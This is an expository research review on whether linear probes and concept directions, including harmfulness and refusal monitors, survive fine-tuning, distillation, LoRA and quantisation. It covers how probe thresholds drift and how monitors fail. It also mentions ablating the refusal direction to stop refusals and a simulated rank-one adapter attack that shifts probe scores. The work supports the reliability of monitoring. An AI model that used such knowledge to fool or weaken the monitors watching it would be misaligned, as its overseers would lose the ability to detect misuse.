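# Reusing linear probes and concept directions after a model is fine-tuned

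## What probes and concept directions are, and what fine-tuning changes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a language model's input, such as whether a request is harmful, from the numbers the model computes internally while processing it. A concept direction is a vector in the space of those numbers along which the property varies. Researchers fit both to one version of a model. When developers then fine-tune that version (train it further, on new data or towards a new goal) or compress it, the internal numbers change. The old probe will still return a score for the new model, but whether that score means the same thing is uncertain and depends partly on what the probe was for.

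### Activations, probes and directions

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. That vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as the residual stream: at any depth it is the embedding plus the outputs of every earlier layer. For one token at layer *l*,

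*x*(*l*+1) = *x*(*l*) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*),

where *a*(*l*) is the output of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and *m*(*l*) is the output of its feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. The entries of *x* are the activations. Their number is the model's width: 4,096 per token in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. A researcher who wants one vector per prompt has to choose a layer, and then either choose a token or average over several.

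Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the general recipe for a probe: run a trained model on labelled inputs, record its internal representations, and train a second classifier to predict the labels from them. In a linear probe this second classifier has a single weight for each activation, and its score is

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*,

the weighted sum of the activations plus a constant offset *b*. With logistic regression, a common fitting method, a score of zero corresponds to a predicted probability of one half. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fits probes for harmful requests and first standardises each activation, subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, so that activations with large values do not dominate. Those means and standard deviations are part of the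 probe as much as *w* and *b* are, which is easy to forget when the model changes. The geometry matters too. The score depends only on the component of *x* along *w*, so an update can move activations a long way at right angles to *w* without altering a single score.

There is a cruder way to get a direction, with no optimisation at all. Average the activations over inputs that have the property, average them over inputs that lack it, and subtract:

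*r* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋.

The difference-in-means direction *r* is the mean activation on one class of prompts minus the mean on the other. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computed such vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for each candidate layer and token position, and kept the one that worked best on validation prompts. Projecting an activation onto *r* gives a score, so the direction can serve as a probe. It will generally differ from the weight vector *w* of a logistic regression trained on the same prompts, because subtracting means ignores how much activations vary within each class. Logistic regression is sensitive to that variation and can shift weight away from noisy coordinates.

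Linear probes and concept directions both assume that the property varies along a line. This assumption in its general form is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for not consistently treating it as falsifiable. The strong form, that networks represent every feature as a direction, has counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is still tenable, but evidence for one feature in one model is little evidence for other features or models. Lee and colleagues would therefore tie every such claim to a specific model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. On this view, "the harmfulness direction" is shorthand for a vector that somebody found at one layer of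 one model with one set of prompts. Fine-tuning changes the model, while the researcher keeps the same location, definition and dataset.

### Reading a property and steering behaviour

Reading with a direction means computing a score from the activations without changing them. Steering with it means changing the activations while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. Arditi and colleagues steered in two ways. They added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, *x*′ = *x* + *r*, at every token position. They also removed the component along the unit vector *r̂*, *x*′ = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *x*), at every layer and position. If *r* is a refusal direction, adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

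A direction that works well for reading a concept from a model's activations may not work well for steering the model. Belinkov's reason is that the probe is trained separately from the model, so it can use information in the activations that plays no part in the model's output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains why steering is expected to work: if the model encodes a feature as a single direction, moving along that direction directly changes the feature. But researchers only have an estimate of the direction, and according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), an estimate from limited data can mix in other factors that accompany the concept in the dataset. For example, if the harmful prompts in a training set are also longer, the estimated direction may partly represent length. A probe that uses this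 direction will do well on any test set where harmful prompts are also longer, but steering with it will change the model's representation of length as well as harmfulness.

### What an update does to a model

A base model has been pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example answers, so the model learns to imitate them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the earlier model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and weight updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

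An instruct model, the kind that holds a conversation, often goes through several such stages in a row. Some developers publish the intermediate versions, so researchers can apply the same probe to each. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses four versions of OLMo-2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final instruct model.

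Distillation here means SFT on answers that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek made the distilled models in Tsatsos's study by training existing base models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1, without adding an RL stage.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how the weights can change, and developers can combine it with any of the training signals above. It keeps each chosen weight matrix *W* fixed and learns a correction *BA*, the product of a tall, thin matrix *B* and a short, wide matrix *A*. The layer then computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable numbers, while *W* has nearly 16.8 million. The correction can still have a large effect on the activations, because it can be large along the few directions it changes.

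Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's existing weights to lower precision, for example from 16 bits to 4. It does not train the model on anything new. QLoRA quantises a model and then trains a low-rank correction on top of it.

### Why old and new activations are comparable at all

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) defines an update as a change to a model's weights or numerical precision that keeps its architecture and its tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. Layer 16 of the old model therefore corresponds to layer 16 of the new one, the vectors have the same length, and the same text yields the same tokens, so the sum *w* · *x* + *b* can at least be computed for the new model.

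Being able to compute a probe's output on another model doesn't guarantee that the output is meaningful. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Two models trained separately from scratch therefore have no particular reason to share coordinates, even if their shapes agree, and a probe moved from one to the other would weight the wrong things. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) handles that case by fitting a translation from each model's activations into a common space, where a single probe can serve them all. Fine-tuning is more promising because it starts from the old weights, and so from the old coordinates, though how far it moves away from them has to be measured.

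Public releases can also differ in more than their weights. Shire and Kim require the same parameter count and width on both sides, which excludes the step from Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and they separately report a Mistral release that changed the tokeniser. Some of the pairs they keep differ in how the model encodes token positions. Others differ in the chat template (the fixed text and special tokens around a user's message), and that difference alone can change activations.

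### Why people keep an old probe

A probe takes little compute to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the monitored model has already computed the activations, so only the probe itself adds compute, whereas monitoring with a second language model of comparable capability could double the total. Their work informed misuse monitors that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

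According to Tsatsos, refitting a probe for each successor model means collecting labelled prompts again, extracting the new model's activations and fitting again. This somewhat overstates the work when the labels describe the prompts, because a harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it, and anyone who kept the labelled prompts can rerun them. New labels are needed when they describe the model's own behavior, such as whether it deceived a user, because the new model may behave differently on the same prompt. Researchers can also use a frozen probe as a fixed measure across a series of model versions.

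It is unclear how often companies replace a model but keep using the monitor built for it. Duan treats this as routine, while Shire and Kim say they assume it in their study.

### Ranking, thresholds and error rates

A monitor flags an input when the probe's score reaches a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. The two rates at the threshold in use make up the probe's operating point.

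For example, a probe might score five benign prompts at −2.0, −1.0, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, and four harmful prompts at 0.4, 1.2, 2.0 and 3.0. At a threshold of 1.0, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts and no benign ones, so its true-positive rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is 0%. At a threshold of 0.3, it flags all four harmful prompts but also one benign prompt, so the rates rise to 100% and 20%.

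AUC (also written AUROC) is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and it needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The nine prompts make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt. The harmful prompt scores lower in one pair (0.4 against 0.8), so the AUC is 19/20, or 0.95.

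If an update adds 1.0 to every score, the order of the prompts and the AUC stay the same. But two benign prompts, now at 1.1 and 1.8, cross the old threshold of 1.0, raising the false-positive rate from 0% to 40%. Shire and Kim use this argument to explain why checking AUC cannot show whether an operating point still holds.

They choose the threshold so that the probe flags at most 1% of a stored set of benign prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest benign score. It therefore depends on a few extreme prompts, while AUC averages over every pair of positive and negative examples. Tsatsos instead uses the default threshold of zero, which isn't chosen to give a particular error rate.

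### The frozen-probe test

In the usual experiment, the researcher fits a probe on the old model and freezes *w*, *b*, the standardisation, the layer and any threshold. They then run held-out prompts through both models and score both sets of activations with the frozen probe. For reference, they also train a fresh probe, called the refit probe, on the new model at the same layer and with the same training prompts.

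The frozen probe's old AUC isn't enough to judge how well it works on the new model, so a refit probe is needed for comparison. Suppose the frozen probe's AUC falls from 0.90 on the old model to 0.86 on the new one. If a refit probe reaches 0.95, the new model separates the classes better than the old one did, and the frozen probe falls short by 0.09, not 0.04. If the refit probe also reaches only 0.86, the frozen probe does as well as a new one, and the property has become harder to decode at that layer.

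A gap between frozen and refit probes is evidence that the old probe has become a worse fit for the model, but it does not explain why. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions against splitting the gap into a part due to rotation and a part due to lost information. The refit probe also only estimates what information is available. With few labels it may fall short of the best linear classifier, and it may rely on cues that the old probe never used. Belinkov describes a control for a related problem, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe learns those too, its accuracy on the real labels reflects its capacity to memorise more than anything in the model.

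Some studies also classify probes as stale or not. Duan considers only probes with an initial AUC of at least 0.75, and calls a probe stale if its AUC falls by 0.05 or more or ends below 0.70. These cut-offs are conventions, and they apply only to how well a probe ranks examples.

### Four questions inside "does it still work?"

| Question about the new model | What a researcher measures |
|---|---|
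| Is the property still linearly decodable? | AUC of a refit probe |
| Does the old direction still rank inputs? | AUC of the frozen probe |
| Does the old threshold still hold? | False- and true-positive rates of the frozen probe at that threshold |
| Does steering along the old direction still work? | Change in the model's output after adding or removing the direction |

If the frozen probe ranks inputs well, the property is linearly decodable, since the probe is itself a linear decoder. The property can still be decodable when the frozen probe ranks poorly, because the information may now lie along a different direction. Good ranking doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works, as the nine prompts show. Even if the false-positive rate stays on target, the probe is of little use if its true-positive rate has fallen sharply.

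Steering may fail even when a probe still works. For example, fine-tuning could leave a model's harmfulness direction readable but make its refusals depend on something else. The frozen probe would then still detect harmfulness accurately, but adding the old vector would not change the model's answers.

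## Theory: when a fixed direction can survive a change of weights

To follow what an update does to a frozen probe, it helps to write the probe for raw activations. Divide each weight by the old standard deviation of its coordinate, and *w* and *b* then absorb the standardisation. If the update moves a prompt's activation from *x* to *x*′, the prompt's score changes by

Δ*s* = *w* · (*x*′ − *x*).

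Only movement along *w* changes the probe's output. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) call the directions orthogonal to *w* the probe-invisible subspace. For several probes, this subspace contains the directions orthogonal to every probe's weight vector.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the update acts on all activations through one matrix and one constant vector, *x*′ = *Mx* + *c*. The frozen probe's score on the new model is then

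*s*′ = (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *x* + *w* · *c* + *b*.

Running the old probe on the new model is therefore equivalent to running a probe with weights *M*ᵀ*w* on the old model. The ranking of all possible inputs stays the same if *M*ᵀ*w* is a positive multiple of *w*. The scores also stay the same if that multiple is 1 and *w* · *c* is zero.

### Error rates under a shift, a stretch and a loss of signal

Let benign prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful prompts the same with mean *d*′. The quantity *d*′ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. Draw one prompt from each class and subtract the benign score from the harmful one. The difference is normal with mean *d*′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the harmful prompt ranks higher whenever the difference is positive. Hence

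AUC = Φ(*d*′/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

With *d*′ = 2, the AUC is 0.921. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 37% of harmful ones. The table shows how several updates affect this probe. Its last column assumes that no other direction holds further information about the class.

| Change on the new model | Frozen AUC | False positives | Detection | Refit AUC |
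|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.921 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.921 |
| All scores stretch by a factor of 1.5 about the benign mean | 0.921 | 6.0% | 67% | 0.921 |
| Each class spreads by a factor of 1.5 about its own mean | 0.827 | 6.0% | 41% | 0.827 |
| The class difference rotates by 30° | 0.890 | 1.0% | 28% | 0.921 |
| The class means move closer, to *d*′ = 1.73 | 0.890 | 1.0% | 28% | 0.890 |

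Shifting all scores up by the same amount leaves the AUC at 0.921 but multiplies false positives by nine if the threshold stays fixed. The detection rate also rises, but this doesn't mean the probe has improved, because lowering the threshold on the old model would have had the same effect. An equal downward shift would cut detection to 9% and false positives to 0.04%, again without changing the AUC.

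The spread of scores can change in two ways. If all scores stretch by the same factor, their order stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. If the scores within each class spread out while the class means stay the same, the classes overlap more and the AUC falls too.

The last two rows are identical for the frozen probe, and only the refit AUC distinguishes a rotation from a loss of signal.

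### Rotation and the cosine rule

Tsatsos derives how much class separation a frozen probe loses to a rotation in the simplest case. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with spread *σ* in every direction, and the class means lie *d*′*σ* apart. A probe whose direction *w* lies along the line between the means captures the full separation. If that line rotates away from *w* by an angle *θ*, the distance between the means along *w* shrinks to *d*′*σ* cos *θ*, while the spread stays *σ*. The frozen probe therefore keeps a fraction cos *θ* of the separation in the new model.

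At 30° the share is 0.866, which lowers *d*′ from 2 to 1.73 and the AUC from 0.921 to 0.890. The cosine changes slowly near 0°, so moderate rotations remove little of the separation. The rotations of 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured in released models would remove between 4% and 18% of it. A 60° rotation removes half and lowers the AUC to 0.760.

The rule gives the frozen probe's separation as a fraction of the separation available in the *new* model, not the old one. Suppose the class difference gains a component at right angles to *w* and loses nothing along *w*. If the angle grows to 30°, the available separation rises from 2 to 2.31. The frozen probe's separation is still 0.866 × 2.31 = 2, so its AUC is unchanged, although a refit probe would do better, at 0.949.

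Real activations do not form spherical clusters, and the direction a logistic regression learns generally differs from the difference in means that Tsatsos uses to compute *θ*. Tsatsos therefore treats the cosine as a reference point, not as a model of the data.

The rotation row of the table also assumes that the benign mean score does not change. If the class difference instead rotates about the midpoint between the classes, the benign mean score rises by 0.13 and the false positive rate becomes 1.4%. Rotating the whole activation space about its origin can change the scores far more. Activations are not centred on the origin, so the rotation also moves their common mean, which shifts every score.

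### Predicting the new false-positive rate from two moments

For the threshold alone, Shire and Kim need only the benign scores. Let *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ be their mean and standard deviation on the old model, and *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ the same on the new one. The two-moment model takes each old score *f* and moves it to

*f̃* = *μ*₁ + (*f* − *μ*₀) · *σ*₁/*σ*₀.

The modelled false-positive rate is the share of these values that reach the old threshold *T*. Since the formula transforms the actual old scores, it preserves the shape of their distribution, including any heavy upper tail. If the scores are Gaussian, the rate has a closed form:

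false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁).

In the running example, raising the benign mean by 0.5 takes the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, and widening the spread by 20% takes it to 2.6%. Both together take it to 6.4%, which is a larger increase than the two separate increases combined. The closed form also implies that the same shift multiplies the false-positive rate more when the threshold is stricter. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a 5% rate by about 5, a 1% rate by 9 and a 0.1% rate by 18.

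Shire and Kim note that the two-moment model explains a change in the false-positive rate but does not forecast it, because *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ come from the same prompts used to measure that rate. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in most of their tests. They also use the Gaussian formula to build a separate check for deployers. It computes the expected false-positive rate before and after an update from the moments of stored benign prompts, and flags the update if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Neither the model nor the check uses harmful prompts, so a deployer needs other data to find the new detection rate.

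### Why a cosine between two directions can mislead

Researchers often summarise an update by the cosine between the old concept direction and the new one. This cosine depends on the scale of each coordinate. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the first coordinate grows tenfold in both, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 0.98. The same rescaling leaves a probe's scores unchanged if the probe's weight on the first coordinate shrinks tenfold.

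The problem arises in practice because residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, which dominate a raw cosine. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor, Tsatsos got raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which group of prompts was held out. Tsatsos therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing directions. Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations instead changed the average cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers used.

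A low cosine similarity between the weight vectors of two fitted probes is weak evidence that the underlying direction changed, because regularised regressions can produce different weights even when it has not.

A cosine near zero should also be compared with a reference value. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√4096 = 1/64. Its average absolute value is √(2/(4096π)), or about 0.0125. Shire and Kim confirmed this with randomly drawn directions, 95% of which had absolute cosines between 0.0005 and 0.035.

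A shift almost at right angles to the probe can still change the scores if it is large, because the movement along the probe is the length of the shift times its cosine with the probe. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mean benign activation moved by 51 units in standardised coordinates. The cosine between this shift and the probe was only 0.041, but the activation still moved about 2.1 units along the probe, and detection at the frozen threshold rose by 27 percentage points.

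Sampling error can distort the comparison even if the model has not changed at all. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates the cosine to expect between two estimated directions. For two independent estimates of the same direction, each from *n* prompts split evenly between the classes, the values follow

expected cosine = *ρ*²/(*ρ*² + 4*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the model's width and *ρ* is the distance between the class means in units of the noise per coordinate. With 512 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the expected cosine is 0.22 for *ρ* = 3 and 0.97 for *ρ* = 30, and simulations agree closely. So two estimates from one unchanged model can look almost unrelated.

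A very high cosine can also be uninformative. For part of the range of *ρ* that Varshney considers, the expected cosine exceeds 0.996, so a reported cosine of 0.996 would then be no evidence that the direction was preserved. Using the same prompts on both models makes the two estimates agree more closely, because they share much of their sampling error.

### What a low-rank correction can reach

LoRA is the update whose algebra says most about where activations can move. Suppose the adapted matrix writes to the residual stream and receives the input *h*. The correction adds *BAh* to its output, so for a probe that reads the stream right there,

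Δ*s* = *w* · *BAh* = (*B*ᵀ*w*) · (*Ah*).

The movement always lies in the span of the columns of *B*. Any probe whose weight vector is orthogonal to all those columns gives the same scores as before. Every probe also gives the same score as before on an input for which *Ah* is zero. With rank 16 and width 4,096, the weight vectors orthogonal to the columns of *B* form a space of 4,080 dimensions. A randomly oriented *w* would have a component in the span of *B*'s columns only about a sixteenth as long as *w* itself.

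This protection is weaker than it sounds because training does not choose *B* at random. A rank-one update can shift almost every score by the same amount if *B* points along *w* and *A* responds to the component that all the activations share. Shire and Kim use a trained rank-one adapter to do this in one of their simulated attacks.

The protection weakens further with depth. Each transformer layer has two matrices that write to the residual stream, so rank-16 corrections to both across twelve layers can write directly into as many as 384 dimensions. Later layers then process the altered stream through normalisation, attention and non-linear feed-forward blocks. The original weights of these blocks are not limited to low rank, so their outputs can change in directions outside the span of any *B*. Low rank alone therefore gives no guarantee about a given probe at a later layer.

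### Feature distortion

The training data are another constraint, in addition to the form of the weight change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies how gradient descent changes a model's features on inputs unlike its training data. It compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new output layer, or head, on frozen features.

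Their theorem concerns a two-layer linear network, *f*(*x*) = *v* · *Bx*. The matrix *B* turns a *d*-dimensional input into *k* features, and *v* is the head. The setting has several assumptions:

- The training inputs span a subspace *S* of fewer than *d* − *k* dimensions, while the test inputs vary in every direction.
- The pretrained matrix *B*₀ lies within a distance *ε* of an ideal one, *B*\*.
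- Training minimises squared error by gradient descent with vanishingly small steps.

The gradient with respect to *B* is built entirely from training inputs. For an input *u* at right angles to all of them, the gradient times *u* is zero, so the features *Bu* never change. Features of inputs inside *S* do change, and the head adapts to the changed ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that at every moment of training the test error *L* satisfies

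√*L* ≥ √*σ*ₘᵢₙ · [ (cos *θ*ₘₐₓ/√*k*) · min(*φ*, *φ*²/‖*w*\*‖) / (1 + ‖*w*\*‖)² − *ε* ].

Here *σ*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of the test inputs' second-moment matrix, and *w*\* is the true linear function. The angle *θ*ₘₐₓ is the largest principal angle between the row space of *B*₀ and the directions outside *S*, and the theorem requires its cosine to be positive. The term *φ* measures how poorly the initial head aligns with the best one. With good features (small *ε*) and a random head (large *φ*), the bound is positive throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help.

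In a two-dimensional example, the true output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, the pretrained feature is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and every training input has *x*₂ = 0. Training only the head sets it to 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning both the feature and the head, with the head starting at zero, produces the feature 1.60*x*₁ + *x*₂ and a head of 1.25. The output is then 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂, which is correct on the training data but wrong whenever *x*₂ is not zero.

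The theorem is about the new head, but the toy case also shows how fine-tuning would affect an old probe. A frozen probe that reads the feature directly gave the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score before fine-tuning, but gives them 1.60 and 1 afterward. Scores for inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data have shifted relative to scores for other inputs, so no single new threshold corrects both.

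It is doubtful how far this theory carries over to language models. Kumar and colleagues tested image models. Compared with training only the head, fine-tuning was on average about 2 points more accurate on familiar data and 7 points less accurate on shifted data, which fits the theory. But when they measured the features of one network before and after fine-tuning, the average movement was 0.0188 on familiar inputs and 0.0167 on unfamiliar ones, whereas in the linear theory features do not move for inputs outside the training span. Instruction tuning also normally starts from the pretrained output layer instead of a random one, which removes much of the misalignment that the bound depends on. Kumar and colleagues found that features move much less when the head is fitted before fine-tuning.

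### Identical outputs and different coordinates

The rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe shows that a probe can fail after the weights change even if the model's behaviour stays identical. Lee and Kondor work out which changes of coordinates are possible at the final layer. They consider two models that compute their logits (the output scores for each token) from a final hidden state through a linear readout. If the logits agree on every input, the hidden states span the whole space, and both readout matrices have full column rank, then a unique invertible linear map carries one model's final states to the other's. If the readouts have biases, the map can also include a constant translation.

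The map can be any invertible function. For example, doubling every final state and halving the readout matrix leaves the logits unchanged but doubles *w* · *x* for every probe. If the new states are *g*(*x*), the probe *f* must become *f* ∘ *g*⁻¹ to preserve its scores, but a frozen probe remains *f*.

If fine-tuning leaves the readout matrix unchanged, the only map that satisfies the theorem's equations is the identity, so identical logits require identical final states. A LoRA update that doesn't change the readout therefore cannot rotate the final-layer states without changing the logits. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal outputs imply nearly aligned states, with an error that depends on how well conditioned the readout is.

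But developers fine-tune a model to change its outputs, and the theorem covers only the states that enter the readout. Both Tsatsos and Shire and Kim read their probes mostly from middle layers, where Lee and Kondor expect the symmetries to be weaker or only approximate. None of these results gives the size of *w* · (*x*′ − *x*) at a middle layer after a particular round of training. Developers have to measure on the updated model whether benign prompts shift along *w*, how much their scores spread, and whether the class difference turns away from *w* or only grows at right angles to it.

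## Comparisons of internals before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a frozen probe's score by *w* · (*x*′ − *x*). Most research on what fine-tuning does inside a model measures broader properties, such as how much information a layer holds, which components carry out a task, or how well one set of features describes both versions of the model. Much of this research concludes that fine-tuning mainly reuses what pretraining built. Tsatsos treats this as some reason to expect old probes to keep working, but points out that a model can keep most of a representation and still change it too much for a fixed classifier to work.

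### Probing accuracy in BERT and its relatives

The early comparisons used BERT, a 2018 Google language model that users typically fine-tuned for one classification task at a time. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020), Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues compared BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, before and after fine-tuning. They trained linear probes at every layer for three sentence properties, including whether two adjacent words had been swapped. Because they refit the probes after fine-tuning, their results do not show whether the old probe weights would still work.

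Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT to judge grammaticality raised a probe's accuracy at detecting swapped words by an average of 4.73 percentage points in layers 7 to 12, but by only 0.07 points in the lower layers. Fine-tuning it to classify the sentiment of film reviews lowered accuracy by 4.63 points in the upper layers and 1.02 in the lower ones. The upper-layer gain from grammaticality training shrank to 1.45 points when the probe read the average over all tokens instead of the first token, which BERT's classifier uses. One explanation is that fine-tuning mainly moved word-order information the model already had into the first token. The researchers therefore warn against interpreting every change in probe accuracy as knowledge gained or lost.

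How much a model's internals change depends at least as much on the amount of training as on the task. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2022) compares BERT models fine-tuned on full datasets with ones fine-tuned on samples of 7,000 examples or fewer. Before fine-tuning, a probe on the last layer detected swapped words with 83% accuracy. After five passes through 364,000 pairs of possibly duplicate questions, a probe refit to the fine-tuned model reached only 54%, close to guessing. With 7,000 pairs, accuracy fell by less than 6 points. At layer 2, it barely changed in either case. When both versions received the same number of weight updates, the difference at the last layer fell to 0.1 points, so the number of updates mattered more than the variety of the examples.

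A frozen probe would almost certainly have failed on that last layer, since even a newly trained one did. But BERT is a harsh test of probe reuse. Its fine-tuning starts from a randomly initialised output layer, which is the unfavourable case in Kumar and colleagues' theory. Judging duplicate questions may also require little information about word order, whereas instruct models still have to write grammatical text.

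### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Later studies traced computations instead of measuring how much information each layer held. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose skills they knew in advance. In their main experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one. They call such a small addition to an existing skill a wrapper.

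Several results suggested that the models had learned wrappers. At the lower of two fine-tuning learning rates, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make a model count *a*s again. Refit probes usually recovered the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model about as accurately as before. They lost accuracy only at the higher learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate, in models that had almost never counted *b*s during pretraining.

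The team repeated the test on children's-story models that they had fine-tuned to stop producing plot twists. The fine-tuning had suppressed the skill without removing it. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, 44% to 88% of the models' stories had one, compared with 31% for a model that had seen no twists in pretraining.

Wrappers were often in the second half of the network. A probe for the old count would have a good chance of still working after fine-tuning if it read from a layer before the wrapper, and a lower chance if it read from a layer after it.

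Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same kind of reuse in a real language model, Meta's Llama-7B. Their prompts placed seven objects in seven labelled boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. To find the attention heads responsible for the answer, they ran the model on a prompt and on a randomised version of it, copied activations from the second run into the first along one path at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct object fell. This gave a circuit of 72 heads. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average.

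| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. A new search found 175 heads in each of the two arithmetic models, including most of the original heads, so fine-tuning had added to the circuit without replacing it.

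In an experiment more relevant to probes, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of certain heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama's accuracy from 0.66 to that of the fine-tuned models. Llama's later layers could evidently use vectors from the other model, which is good evidence that the two models still shared coordinates. The result is also evidence that fine-tuning had changed the vectors, because identical ones would not have affected Llama's accuracy. A circuit can therefore keep the same heads in the same roles while the activations that a probe reads change.

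### Using one feature dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions *d*ⱼ, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

where most of the strengths *z*ⱼ are zero. The autoencoder computes each strength from a weighted sum of the activations, with weights that stay fixed after training. Applying a base model's dictionary to its instruct model is therefore much like applying thousands of frozen linear probes at once, except that researchers usually score the reconstruction as a whole.

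In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a middle layer of several base models and their chat versions. They replaced the chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. Tsatsos reports that for Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary recovered 98.85% of the chat model's loss and the chat model's own dictionary recovered 99.01%.

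Both numbers look high because the scale runs from the loss with the activations set to zero (10.37) to the loss with the original activations (1.70). Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing a whole layer is an unrealistic baseline. In absolute terms, the base dictionary raised the loss by about 0.100 and the chat dictionary by about 0.086. The base dictionary was still only slightly worse, although it used more active features per token.

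These results exclude activations with extreme norms, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which the base dictionary reconstructed badly. In the Mistral chat model, nearly all of them were at start-of-text tokens and newlines. Chat templates often contain newlines, so a probe that reads activations at a newline may depend on the ones that were excluded. Training the base dictionary further on 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed the bad reconstruction, compared with 800 million tokens to train a new dictionary.

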